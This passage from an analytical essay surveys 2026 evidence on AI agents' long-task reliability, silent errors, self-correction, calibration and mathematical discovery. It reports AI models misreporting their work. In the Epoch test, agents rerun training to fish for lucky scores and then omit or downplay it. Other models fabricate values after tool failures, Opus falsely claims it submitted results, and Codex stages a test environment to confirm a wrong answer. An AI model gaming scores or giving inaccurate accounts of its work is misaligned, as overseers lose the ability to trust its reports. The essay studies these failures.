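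Impossible tasks could produce this pattern, and Naam lists them among the objections he received. An agent whose errors accumulate at a steady rate and whose 50 percent horizon is four hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 77 minutes. If 15 percent of its tasks were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing, its 50 percent horizon would drop to about three hours and its 80 percent horizon to 21 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, it could not reach 80 percent at any length. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, which removes most such cases.

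The two samples also differ in how tasks are chosen and how hours are measured. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. The success rate understates progress if they delegated harder work as agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to delegate the work agents do well. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's figures are estimates of human effort on work whose background the researchers often know well. A bug that takes METR's contractor a day might take the person who wrote the code two hours.

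The success criteria could understate or overstate what agents can do. OpenAI counts a researcher's intervention against the agent, even if the researcher stepped in because the aim had changed. On the other hand, a scoring program may accept code that a colleague would send back, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Naam is therefore right that a horizon of a week on METR's tasks does not mean a model can work unattended in an office for a week. Anyone who forecasts the automation of research from METR's chart alone has not accounted for this difference. His data don't show that the chart is wrong about the tasks it covers, and his case for slow growth depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold.

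### A rewrite in eleven days

Some projects are much longer than anything in METR's set. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took Claude 11 days with one engineer supervising. In March, Cotra had noted that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a giant game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra writes that the results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

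Claude must have made many mistakes in translating the 535,000 lines and then repaired them, because even a rate of about one mistake in 770,000 lines would have given it only an even chance of making none. Bun's existing tests made the repairs practical, since a failing test showed that something was wrong and roughly where. Unlike most projects, this one also started with a complete and exact description of what the new program should do, because anyone could run the old program on the same input and compare the output.

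Claude could also translate many of the files separately, so some of the work resembled METR's thousand one-hour problems more than one very long task. Getting the translated files to work together is harder to divide, and there an early bad decision, for example about how the program manages memory, could have spoiled weeks of later work.

The supervising engineer's contribution is harder to estimate. A person decided that the rewrite was worth doing, picked the language and judged when the result was good enough. If the engineer also corrected the general approach once or twice, those few minutes may have saved days. Under the criterion behind OpenAI's figures, the project wouldn't count as a success if it needed even one correction, which seems wrong for 11 days of work that replaced so much human labor. The rewrite shows that a model can follow a very long plan when tests catch its mistakes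 and a person is available to make decisions, but it doesn't show that Claude would have finished it alone.

### How much of the gap is left

By late 2026, task length alone was no longer much of an obstacle in software work that a program can check. An agent that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks is not reliable, but people also fail some of these tasks, and METR's human completion times exclude failed attempts. Any remaining gap between agents and skilled people in this kind of work is therefore mostly in reliability, and going by METR's trend, it is closing fast.

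In everyday research at OpenAI, more than half of the tasks of two to four hours still needed a person's help in October. The size of the remaining gap depends on how often a capable new colleague would finish the same tasks without asking anyone anything, which nobody has published. If that figure were 80 percent, the gap would be 34 percentage points, down from 57 in March.

Models' ability to plan months of work is largely untested, because the long tasks in these measurements come with their goal already set. The evidence on revising plans is mixed. GPT-5.4 did it badly in PlanBench-XL, but newer models have finished METR's week-long debugging tasks, which require changing course many times, so they must be able to revise a plan when a crash or a failed test shows a problem. The weakness is more likely to persist where there is no such signal, as when the tool returned "tuna".

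## Recognizing one's own errors

Some errors, such as a refund status of "tuna", go unflagged. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes these silent errors from loud ones, which crash a program or produce absurd results. Its example is a simulation of moving atoms that advances time in tiny steps. If the user wants steps of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) and the agent sets them to 10, the simulation crashes immediately, but if the agent sets them to 3, it runs to the end and gives wrong results.

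### How a tool can hide a mistake

In the battery laboratory, a model might write a program that matches humidity records with production batches. If it misspells a column name, the interpreter stops and returns a message with the line number, and the model fixes the line within seconds without having had to detect the error on its own.

Suppose the humidity sensor records universal time while the factory records local time, eight hours behind. The program pairs each batch with the humidity from a different shift. It runs without errors and finds no link between humidity and early failure. The model rules out moisture, and the laboratory spends the next month investigating other causes. The calculations are correct, but they rely on the model's unstated assumption that both records use the same time zone.

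The fact that a program runs is weak evidence that such assumptions are correct. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built 243 factory simulations. Thirty of them ran but answered the question wrongly, a few because the agent had used the wrong unit of time. Eight checks on the simulations' behavior flagged 16 of these 30. The researchers also planted 45 defects in correct simulations, and checking that each simulation could be built and run caught only four of the defects. A simulation in the wrong unit of time is internally consistent, so only a comparison with the original specification can reveal the mistake.

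Curve fitting can hide an error even more thoroughly. If a measured current depends only on the product of two numbers and the model has one of them 2.5 times too high, the fit will make the other 2.5 times too low, and the curve will match the data exactly. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), researchers planted four errors in the guide that an agent followed. The agent rejected coefficients that one error had made thirty times too high. But it copied a relation that lacked a correction for how slowly substances diffuse through porous material, and the fit compensated for the error in a similar way. The team found silent errors in its guide by comparing the results with a separate model of the same device.

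A model's own tests may not help either. A programmer's blog post, *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025 which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named a change, wrote a test that confirmed its answer, and made a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. The programmer then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the answer was wrong. Codex had made the video in an artificial browser environment built to show the failure. This is one anecdote about an old model, but the problem it illustrates is general, because a test is evidence only if it could have given a different result.

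### When a review helps

If no tool flags an error, the model can still review its own answer. But a review can spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is

A(1 − b) + (1 − A)r

Take a model that is right 80 percent of the time and spoils 5 percent of its right answers. If it repairs 10 percent of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. If it repairs 30 percent of them, its accuracy rises to 0.82. The review helps when it repairs more answers than it spoils, so (1 − A)r must be greater than Ab, or

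r/b > A/(1 − A)

For self-review to improve on 80 percent accuracy, a model must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. The required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy, to more than 19 at 95 percent.

Repeating the review doesn't solve this problem. If each round makes a right answer wrong with probability b and corrects a wrong answer with probability r, accuracy approaches r/(r + b) over many rounds, whatever the initial accuracy. With b = 0.05, this limit is 86 percent for r = 0.3 but only 67 percent for r = 0.1.

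A tool that flags errors makes the condition much easier to meet. If the model reconsiders only the answers that a test program rejects, and the program never rejects a correct answer, then b is zero and every repair raises accuracy. If the program catches a share s of the wrong answers, accuracy becomes A + (1 − A)sr. For silent errors, s is zero and the model must rely on its own review.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning. When they asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school-level math problems without telling it which were wrong, its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent. With so few wrong answers to begin with, GPT-4 would have had to be about 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to keep its accuracy from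 falling. Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right, so it could not spoil right answers.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because today's reasoning models do some review of their work before giving their first answer.

In a 2026 study that Albayaydh and colleagues summarize, neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved the results of ten leading agents, partly because the agents couldn't reliably tell which of their attempts had solved the task. If an agent succeeds 40 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include at least one success 92 percent of the time, but picking one of them at random will still succeed only 40 percent of the time.

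Outside checks can make up for much of a model's weakness at recognizing its own errors. On TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning under many constraints, older reasoning models produced acceptable plans about 10 percent of the time, while the best setup with formal verifiers and critics reached about 65 percent. A verifier can detect that a trip costs too much only if someone has stated the budget.

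### Tools that fail without notice

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a bank account, and made every tool call fail. Their main results cover the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose. In most experiments, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash and instructed it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

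In this study, Gemini responded dishonestly 14.1 percent of the time, meaning that it gave a value the tool's result could not support or invented a reason for not answering. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error status | 0.0 percent |
| Status "ok", value blanked out | 45.3 percent |
| Status "ok", value garbled | 23.3 percent |
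| Status "ok", value out of date | 18.6 percent |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1 percent |
| Status "ok", text cut off before the value | 3.5 percent |

The researchers counted both invented numbers and responses that repeated garbled text as if it were the answer. A person would notice a bank balance of "#Zx!!", but another program that received the answer might not.

Requiring Gemini to write a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before answering solved most of the problem, reducing the dishonest share to 0.87 percent. An instruction to check the result, without a set way to report a failure, reduced it only to 6.5 percent. Gemini could evidently recognize most of the failures but often didn't act on them unless the prompt offered an alternative to answering. Developers rarely offer one, and none of the nine agent scaffolds that Sethi and colleagues examined had instructions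 for a failed tool. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, one of the nine, the dishonest share reached 24.7 percent.

The experiment measured r in the self-correction formula, but not b. Every tool call failed, so the results don't show how often the extra line would make a model reject a good value. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a small model from 2025. Even smaller models in the study fabricated answers more often, so larger current models may well do better.

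### A simulator with missing physics

An agent can at least see a garbled bank balance in the tool's output. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the tool works normally but rests on a false assumption. An agent has to measure the thermal properties of a plate of unknown material. It gets data from one heating experiment, can design four more, and has a program that simulates heat flowing through the plate. It adjusts the simulated plate until the temperatures match the measurements, then reports three properties, such as how easily heat flows through the material. For each, it gives a range that it is 95 percent sure contains the true value.

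In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator lacks some physics that affects the real plate. The plate may contain a glued joint, for example, or conduct heat better when it is hot. The agent receives no warning. The researchers know the true values because the "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it gives ranges with 95 percent confidence, about 95 percent of them should contain the true value. On these 38 tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

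| Model | Ranges containing the truth, default setting | Same, at a higher reasoning setting | Typical tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 percent | 98 percent | 20,800, rising to 98,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 percent | 100 percent | 3,300, rising to 19,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 percent | 97 percent | 3,500, rising to 47,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 percent | 89 percent | 2,700, rising to 86,100 |
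| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 percent | 90 percent | 7,400, rising to 95,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 percent | 45 percent | 8,200, rising to 12,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 percent | 21 percent | 800, rising to 8,200 |

The simulator made the error harder to notice. In a practice task with a hidden joint, its best fit looked nearly perfect but gave a conductivity 12 percent too low. The small differences between the measured and simulated temperatures were a clue, because they formed a pattern, unlike random noise, and reached about 25 times the size of the measurement noise. Testing the models' predictions would not have exposed the problem, because on every task with missing physics, the current Claude models and Astra correctly predicted a further measurement to within their stated range.

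A model could get perfect coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues also used a score that penalizes width. On a logarithmic scale, the score is

width of the range + 40 × distance by which it misses the truth

and lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025 and a vague 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, while a confident but wrong 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. Astra did well on this score too. Its typical error was about 0.2 percent, compared with 17 percent for Opus 5.5, and its ranges were no wider.

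Astra succeeded mainly by designing experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. In one task, the material's conductivity rose with temperature, so strong heating produced values that were too high. Opus ran only experiments with strong heating. A line through its two results gives 0.71 at room temperature, close to the true 0.70, but it reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70.

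Noticing the fault and correcting for it were partly separate abilities. Opus named the missing physics in 35 percent of its runs, but only 77 percent of its ranges in those runs contained the true value. Astra named it in 66 percent of its runs, and 82 percent of its ranges in the other runs contained the true value.

Weston and colleagues gave the Claude 5.5 models hints. Reminding the models that their ranges assumed a correct simulator and should be wider made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy to Opus cut its typical error by a factor of 2.5, but Opus also narrowed its ranges, so the share containing the true value rose by only 4 percentage points.

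More reasoning worked much better, though only for some models. At its second-highest setting, Opus wrote about 13 times as much text and became nearly as reliable as Fable 5.2. It did this mostly by working out which of its existing data to trust, rather than by designing gentler experiments as Astra did. This is good evidence that some 2026 models can recognize silent errors without outside feedback, though doing so takes much more text. Length alone is not enough, since Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per task and got only 38 percent of its ranges right.

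About 30 percent of the tasks had nothing wrong with them, and on those all the models typically gave narrow, accurate ranges. So the models that recovered were not simply treating every task as flawed. But the study covers one kind of laboratory problem and compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how far the weaker ones fall short of skilled people.

### Misreading an experiment

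The person or model that designs an experiment can also introduce the fault. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch with a token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models it tested. It could have found the cause with a line of code to count the empty runs that had reached the limit.

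Counting runs cut off by a token limit as wrong answers can create a false effect. For example, a model might get 70 percent of both short and long tasks right when it has enough tokens to finish. If the limit cuts off 4 percent of the short runs and 40 percent of the long ones, the measured accuracies are 0.96 × 70 = 67 percent and 0.60 × 70 = 42 percent. A researcher would see accuracy drop by 25 points with task length and might publish that result, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain.

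People also mistake a token limit for a lack of ability, as Apple's researchers did with the largest puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Weston and colleagues checked for this problem. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 failed to submit an answer in 33 of 198 runs, and all 33 had reached the study's token limit. When the researchers doubled the limit for those runs, 22 ended with an answer. Opus also made an error of its own, stating in 16 of the original 33 runs that it had submitted its results when it hadn't.

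A model can also find faults in its draft by comparing it with somebody else's work, but only if it judges the two fairly. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this preference could see a clean chart by Epoch's designer and still keep its own cluttered one, either because it overlooks particular errors or because it favors its own style.

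Models may also recognize a problem and not report it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to invent a better method for training language models. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

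The models' written reasoning showed that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Prompting these models to look harder for errors would not have helped much, because they already knew about this one.

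### Finding other people's errors

Results from theoretical physics suggest that the best models make few mistakes and can expose those of experts. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones.

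To solve 98 percent of such problems, a model has to avoid or correct nearly all of its mistakes. If a typical solution takes 50 steps, Astra can leave only about one uncorrected mistake in every 2,500 steps. A model has many chances to catch a mistake in physics, for example by comparing a formula with a numerical calculation. Most of the agents, including those built on Astra and Opus 5.5, also ran at their maximum reasoning effort. Opus solved 46 of the 50 problems, which fits its results in the heat study, where it was unreliable at its default setting but reliable with more effort.

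Some of the remaining errors were silent. Without web search, Astra wrongly declared two problems impossible. Search fixed that but led Opus to use starting data from a published paper instead of the values specified in the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found a relevant paper and applied its five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem.

Astra solved the problems independently, without reviewing the experts' work, and exposed the experts' errors when its different answers led people to look again. Any sufficiently accurate solver can expose errors this way. If an expert is wrong on one problem in ten and a model on one in fifty, and their mistakes are independent, then the expert alone is wrong in about 83 percent of their disagreements.

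Solving a problem again helps a model much less in checking its own answer than in checking someone else's, because it may repeat its mistake. If it repeats nine mistakes in ten, comparing the two answers exposes only one in ten. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every run, which suggests that such repetition may be common. A model can therefore be excellent at finding other people's errors and poor at finding its own, even if it reads both equally carefully.

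Finding other people's errors also becomes harder when there is nothing to recalculate, as with the philosophical arguments in METR's November review. The model had to judge the reasoning directly, as it must when it reviews the assumptions behind its own experiment. In the battery laboratory, a second model may notice the eight-hour difference between the clocks if it starts from the raw records, but it cannot if it reads only the first model's conclusions.

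## Producing new ideas

Suppose the battery laboratory corrects the eight-hour clock error, reruns the analysis and still can't explain the early failures. Further checking won't help, because the laboratory now needs an idea nobody there has had.

"New idea" can mean several things. A new combination applies known methods in a new place, such as checking battery seals with a leak test from drug packaging. A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general belief. If the laboratory believes that moisture causes every early failure, one cell that fails early after being assembled on a perfectly dry line refutes that belief. A new proof idea (outside mathematics, a new line of argument) reaches a conclusion that earlier arguments did not. A new concept gives people a tool for later thinking, as "entropy" helped engineers compare very different engines. A new question changes what the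 work is about.

### The claim that models only recombine

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. On that view, any insight in a model's output either came from someone else or arose by chance.

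Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, that he expected models to become excellent students that fill in the gaps in human knowledge, but not to ask the kind of question that overturns it. He argued that training teaches a model to predict what people would probably write, whereas Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had read. He added that tests reward models for answers people already have.

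The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the description of language models as parrots. They provide much less evidence about Wolf's claim, because people had chosen the questions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, at a predictable average rate. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in effect the claim that the count of primes up to x never differs from the standard prediction by much more than √x. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

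The proof is based on a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem about the number of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each of N solutions is a zero repeated m times, then mN ≤ D, so there are at most D/m solutions. A larger m, called the multiplicity, gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians show that a zero is repeated many times by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which had prevented the method from being used on the original problem.

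*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's description of who contributed what. By his account, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right full-scale counterpart. There they looked at theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining about √X of them to handle primes up to X, with each lift standing in for one unit of multiplicity. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens like it.

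The rest of the argument is more conventional. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, the proof has one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes throughout certain very long stretches of the number line. If the hypothesis were false, the sum would exceed that limit somewhere in those stretches.

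So the proof contains a new combination and at least one new proof idea, and Claude supplied a good part of both. But this took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, according to Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, whose reporting appears in a digest by Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Another AI also contributed, since Alpöge's timeline runs from a construction that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16.

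The main tool was a proof checker called Lean. The first version of the proof was 17 million lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it with two independent checking programs and later confirmed a version of 76,000 lines. The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so most of its original length evidently came from something other than ideas.

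### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true or B is false or C is true". There are 2ⁿ possible choices. Researchers had found algorithms faster than trying them all, but the running time of each still grew exponentially with n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which conjectured that no algorithm could avoid this exponential growth.

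OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is 2 raised to the power

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction after n shrinks toward zero as n grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out. It shrinks so slowly that, with logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. Szeider worked through the algorithm's settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it tries every choice unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result matters for theory because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

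Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is the clearer case of unaided discovery. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 while writing 14 million tokens, with no human input. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra's output, those tokens would cost $700. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The bibliography includes work on tensors and octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, alongside the usual 3-SAT literature, so the model may have connected fields that 3-SAT specialists seldom read. This is only a hint, though, since authors also cite work in passing.

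Better evidence that the algorithm contains a real idea is how quickly people simplified it, which they could not have done with a mere pile of calculations. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later.

### A counterexample beyond blind search

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomial formulas to move each point of space to another point. The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which such a rule stretches volume near each point. If that factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, one can undo the rule locally, and the conjecture was that polynomial formulas would then undo it everywhere. Refuting it requires a rule that has a constant nonzero factor and sends two different points to the same place. A computer algebra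 program can confirm both properties almost instantly.

By July 2026, a counterexample that Claude Fable helped to find had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. That month, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A brute-force search over three polynomials of degree up to five in three variables has 168 coefficients to set, and allowing each to be only −1, 0 or 1 already gives 3¹⁶⁸ candidates, or about 10⁸⁰.

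Something therefore greatly narrowed the search. We can't tell what from the final formula, since it would look the same whether its finder had a deep reason to try it or a good feel for which patterns tend to work. This makes counterexamples the hardest results to judge for originality, though they are often the easiest to check.

### A third of the famous problems

Three cases could be unrepresentative. Djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, which avoids choosing problems because AI had solved them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

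Among the top 300 problems in the analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found nearly the same share in OpenAI's release of October 6, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results (21 percent). The two samples overlap, but neither supports the suspicion that AI mainly looks for counterexamples.

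Most of the October results came from a single prompt. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computation behind each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each solved problem cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

People who know the subject have to judge how original the solutions are, because a count of solved problems doesn't measure that. Their early reactions differ from problem to problem. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. He recognized it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated to him, and called those solutions "deeply creative". They are new combinations of a kind that Sauer hadn't found, although he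 was well placed to find them.

OpenAI's partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis looks similar. Its paper presents the contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new sieve (a technique for filtering out numbers with unwanted factors). On Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, people had got stuck trying to define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula. The model's proof does not use such a definition.

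The solution to the Unique Games Conjecture goes further. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no practical algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than the standard technique does. Proofs in the area rely on codes, which write down an answer redundantly so that a quick random test exposes errors. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for much of her career. She found that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike either of the codes she would have expected. She also found the paper unreadable without AI help, and still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. One can call the new code a recombination of older mathematics only in a sense that also covers nearly everything people invent.

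### What a proof checker contributes

A checker helps discovery by making wrong guesses cheap. If each attempt at a proof is right with probability p, then N independent attempts include at least one right proof with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent attempt has probability p = 0.001 of producing a correct proof, a thousand attempts will produce at least one about 63 percent of the time. Lean can check the attempts and accept only correct proofs. Without a checker, someone has to find the correct proof among a thousand plausible ones. Even if an expert accepted every correct proof and only 1 percent of the wrong ones, only about 9 percent of the accepted proofs would be correct.

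The number of attempts needed falls far more when a model can check a proof in pieces. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, or intermediate results, and each attempt at a lemma has a one-in-ten chance of success. The model's chance of getting all ten right in a single pass is 10⁻¹⁰. If it keeps each lemma that the checker accepts and retries the others, it needs about ten attempts per lemma, or 100 in total. But someone still has to propose the right ten lemmas, and that step often requires the new idea. If the model would never propose them, its chance of success is zero however many attempts it makes.

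The October release gives some evidence about how much the checker mattered. Only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. L = RL = BPL, which says that programs with very little memory gain nothing fundamental from random choices, at first had none. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow uses an older theorem to explain why such results are awkward to formalize. Its proof assumes that a computer can combine some strings of bits quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow didn't mention it when he wrote out the proof, but proving it in Lean is very laborious. OpenAI added a Lean proof of L = RL = BPL later, so a full formal check is very unlikely to have guided the model to the answer, though the model may have checked fragments along the way.

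Making a huge number of attempts doesn't explain the release well either. Each result took an average of three hours of computation, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. Three hours is still enough to try several approaches, and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm took 14 million tokens, enough for 700 approaches at 20,000 tokens each.

That leaves better weights as the most likely main source. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Astra scores 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, against 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions have definite answers, so neither model needed a proof checker. But the questions also have known solutions, so a high score shows mathematical skill more than originality.

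To separate the causes, a company could give an older and a newer model problems that mathematicians solved after both models' training data ended. Each model would try the problems with and without the proof checker Lean, at several token budgets. If the newer model without Lean solved problems that the older one missed even with Lean and ten times as many tokens, the gain would have come from the weights. If the two models performed equally well once both had Lean, the gain would have come mostly from filtering guesses. Specialists could then rate the key step of each proof without knowing which model wrote it.

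Even this design would miss part of the checker's influence. Companies can reward a model during training for proofs that a checker accepts, and the habits it learns that way stay in its weights even when it works without a checker. So the comparison would measure only what Lean adds while the model works on a problem, and anything the model had learned from Lean during training would count as ability it has without the tool.

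### Answers and concepts

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that when he was a new graduate student in 1985, his adviser gave him a messy manuscript with an important proof. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. Mathematicians are now in the same position with many AI proofs at once.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced on November 20 by how well people understood them. The proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction, had a clear strategy but needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis existed only in Lean. Rubinstein is working on a readable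 proof of the original Riemann hypothesis, and his 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the problem to thirteen statements in classical terms that still need written proofs.

A readable paper may not describe the proof that the computer checked. Torres summarizes an article by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Both proofs can be correct, but somebody who studied the paper to learn why the theorem holds would learn a different argument from the one the computer checked.

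How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an April essay by a mathematician, opens with the geometer Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes the theorem he ranks as his second best. Its proof takes a few pages of ordinary algebra, after preliminaries he considers even easier. The hard part was seeing which definitions to make. Lists of open problems don't include work like that, so counting solved problems can't show whether AI is doing it.

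The test of a new concept is whether other people use it, and two months is very little time for that. One good sign is that a mathematician has already built on an AI result. Within weeks, the construction that OpenAI announced on October 6 set Alpöge on the path to the Riemann hypothesis. Moshkovitz's strange code may prove equally useful, or people may replace it with something simpler and forget it.

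### Research ideas outside mathematics

Elsewhere, the most direct evidence comes from two studies of research on language models, both using models from 2024. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts and a model write research proposals on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the model's ideas more novel and slightly less feasible.

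*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, tested how ideas from both groups worked in practice. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned one idea, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper on it. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the scores for the model's ideas fell more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The model's proposals had evidently sounded better than they were. An idea can seem original on paper because readers don't see the practical reason people have avoided it.

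The first study also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct. This weakens the case for making more attempts, because N in the formula above is the number of independent tries. If one idea in a thousand is good, 4,000 independent ideas have a 98 percent chance of including a good one, but 200 have only an 18 percent chance.

Models have improved greatly since 2024, but no comparable study has carried through the ideas of current ones. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's agents outdid two human researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model, but in Epoch's November tests of research tasks, models reused existing ideas. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post by an OpenAI executive, mentions more than 40 diagnoses that specialists at Boston Children's Hospital reached with AI's help in previously unsolved cases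 of rare disease. Such a diagnosis is extremely valuable to the patient, but it applies knowledge that medicine may already have rather than introducing a new concept.

### What sceptics can still say

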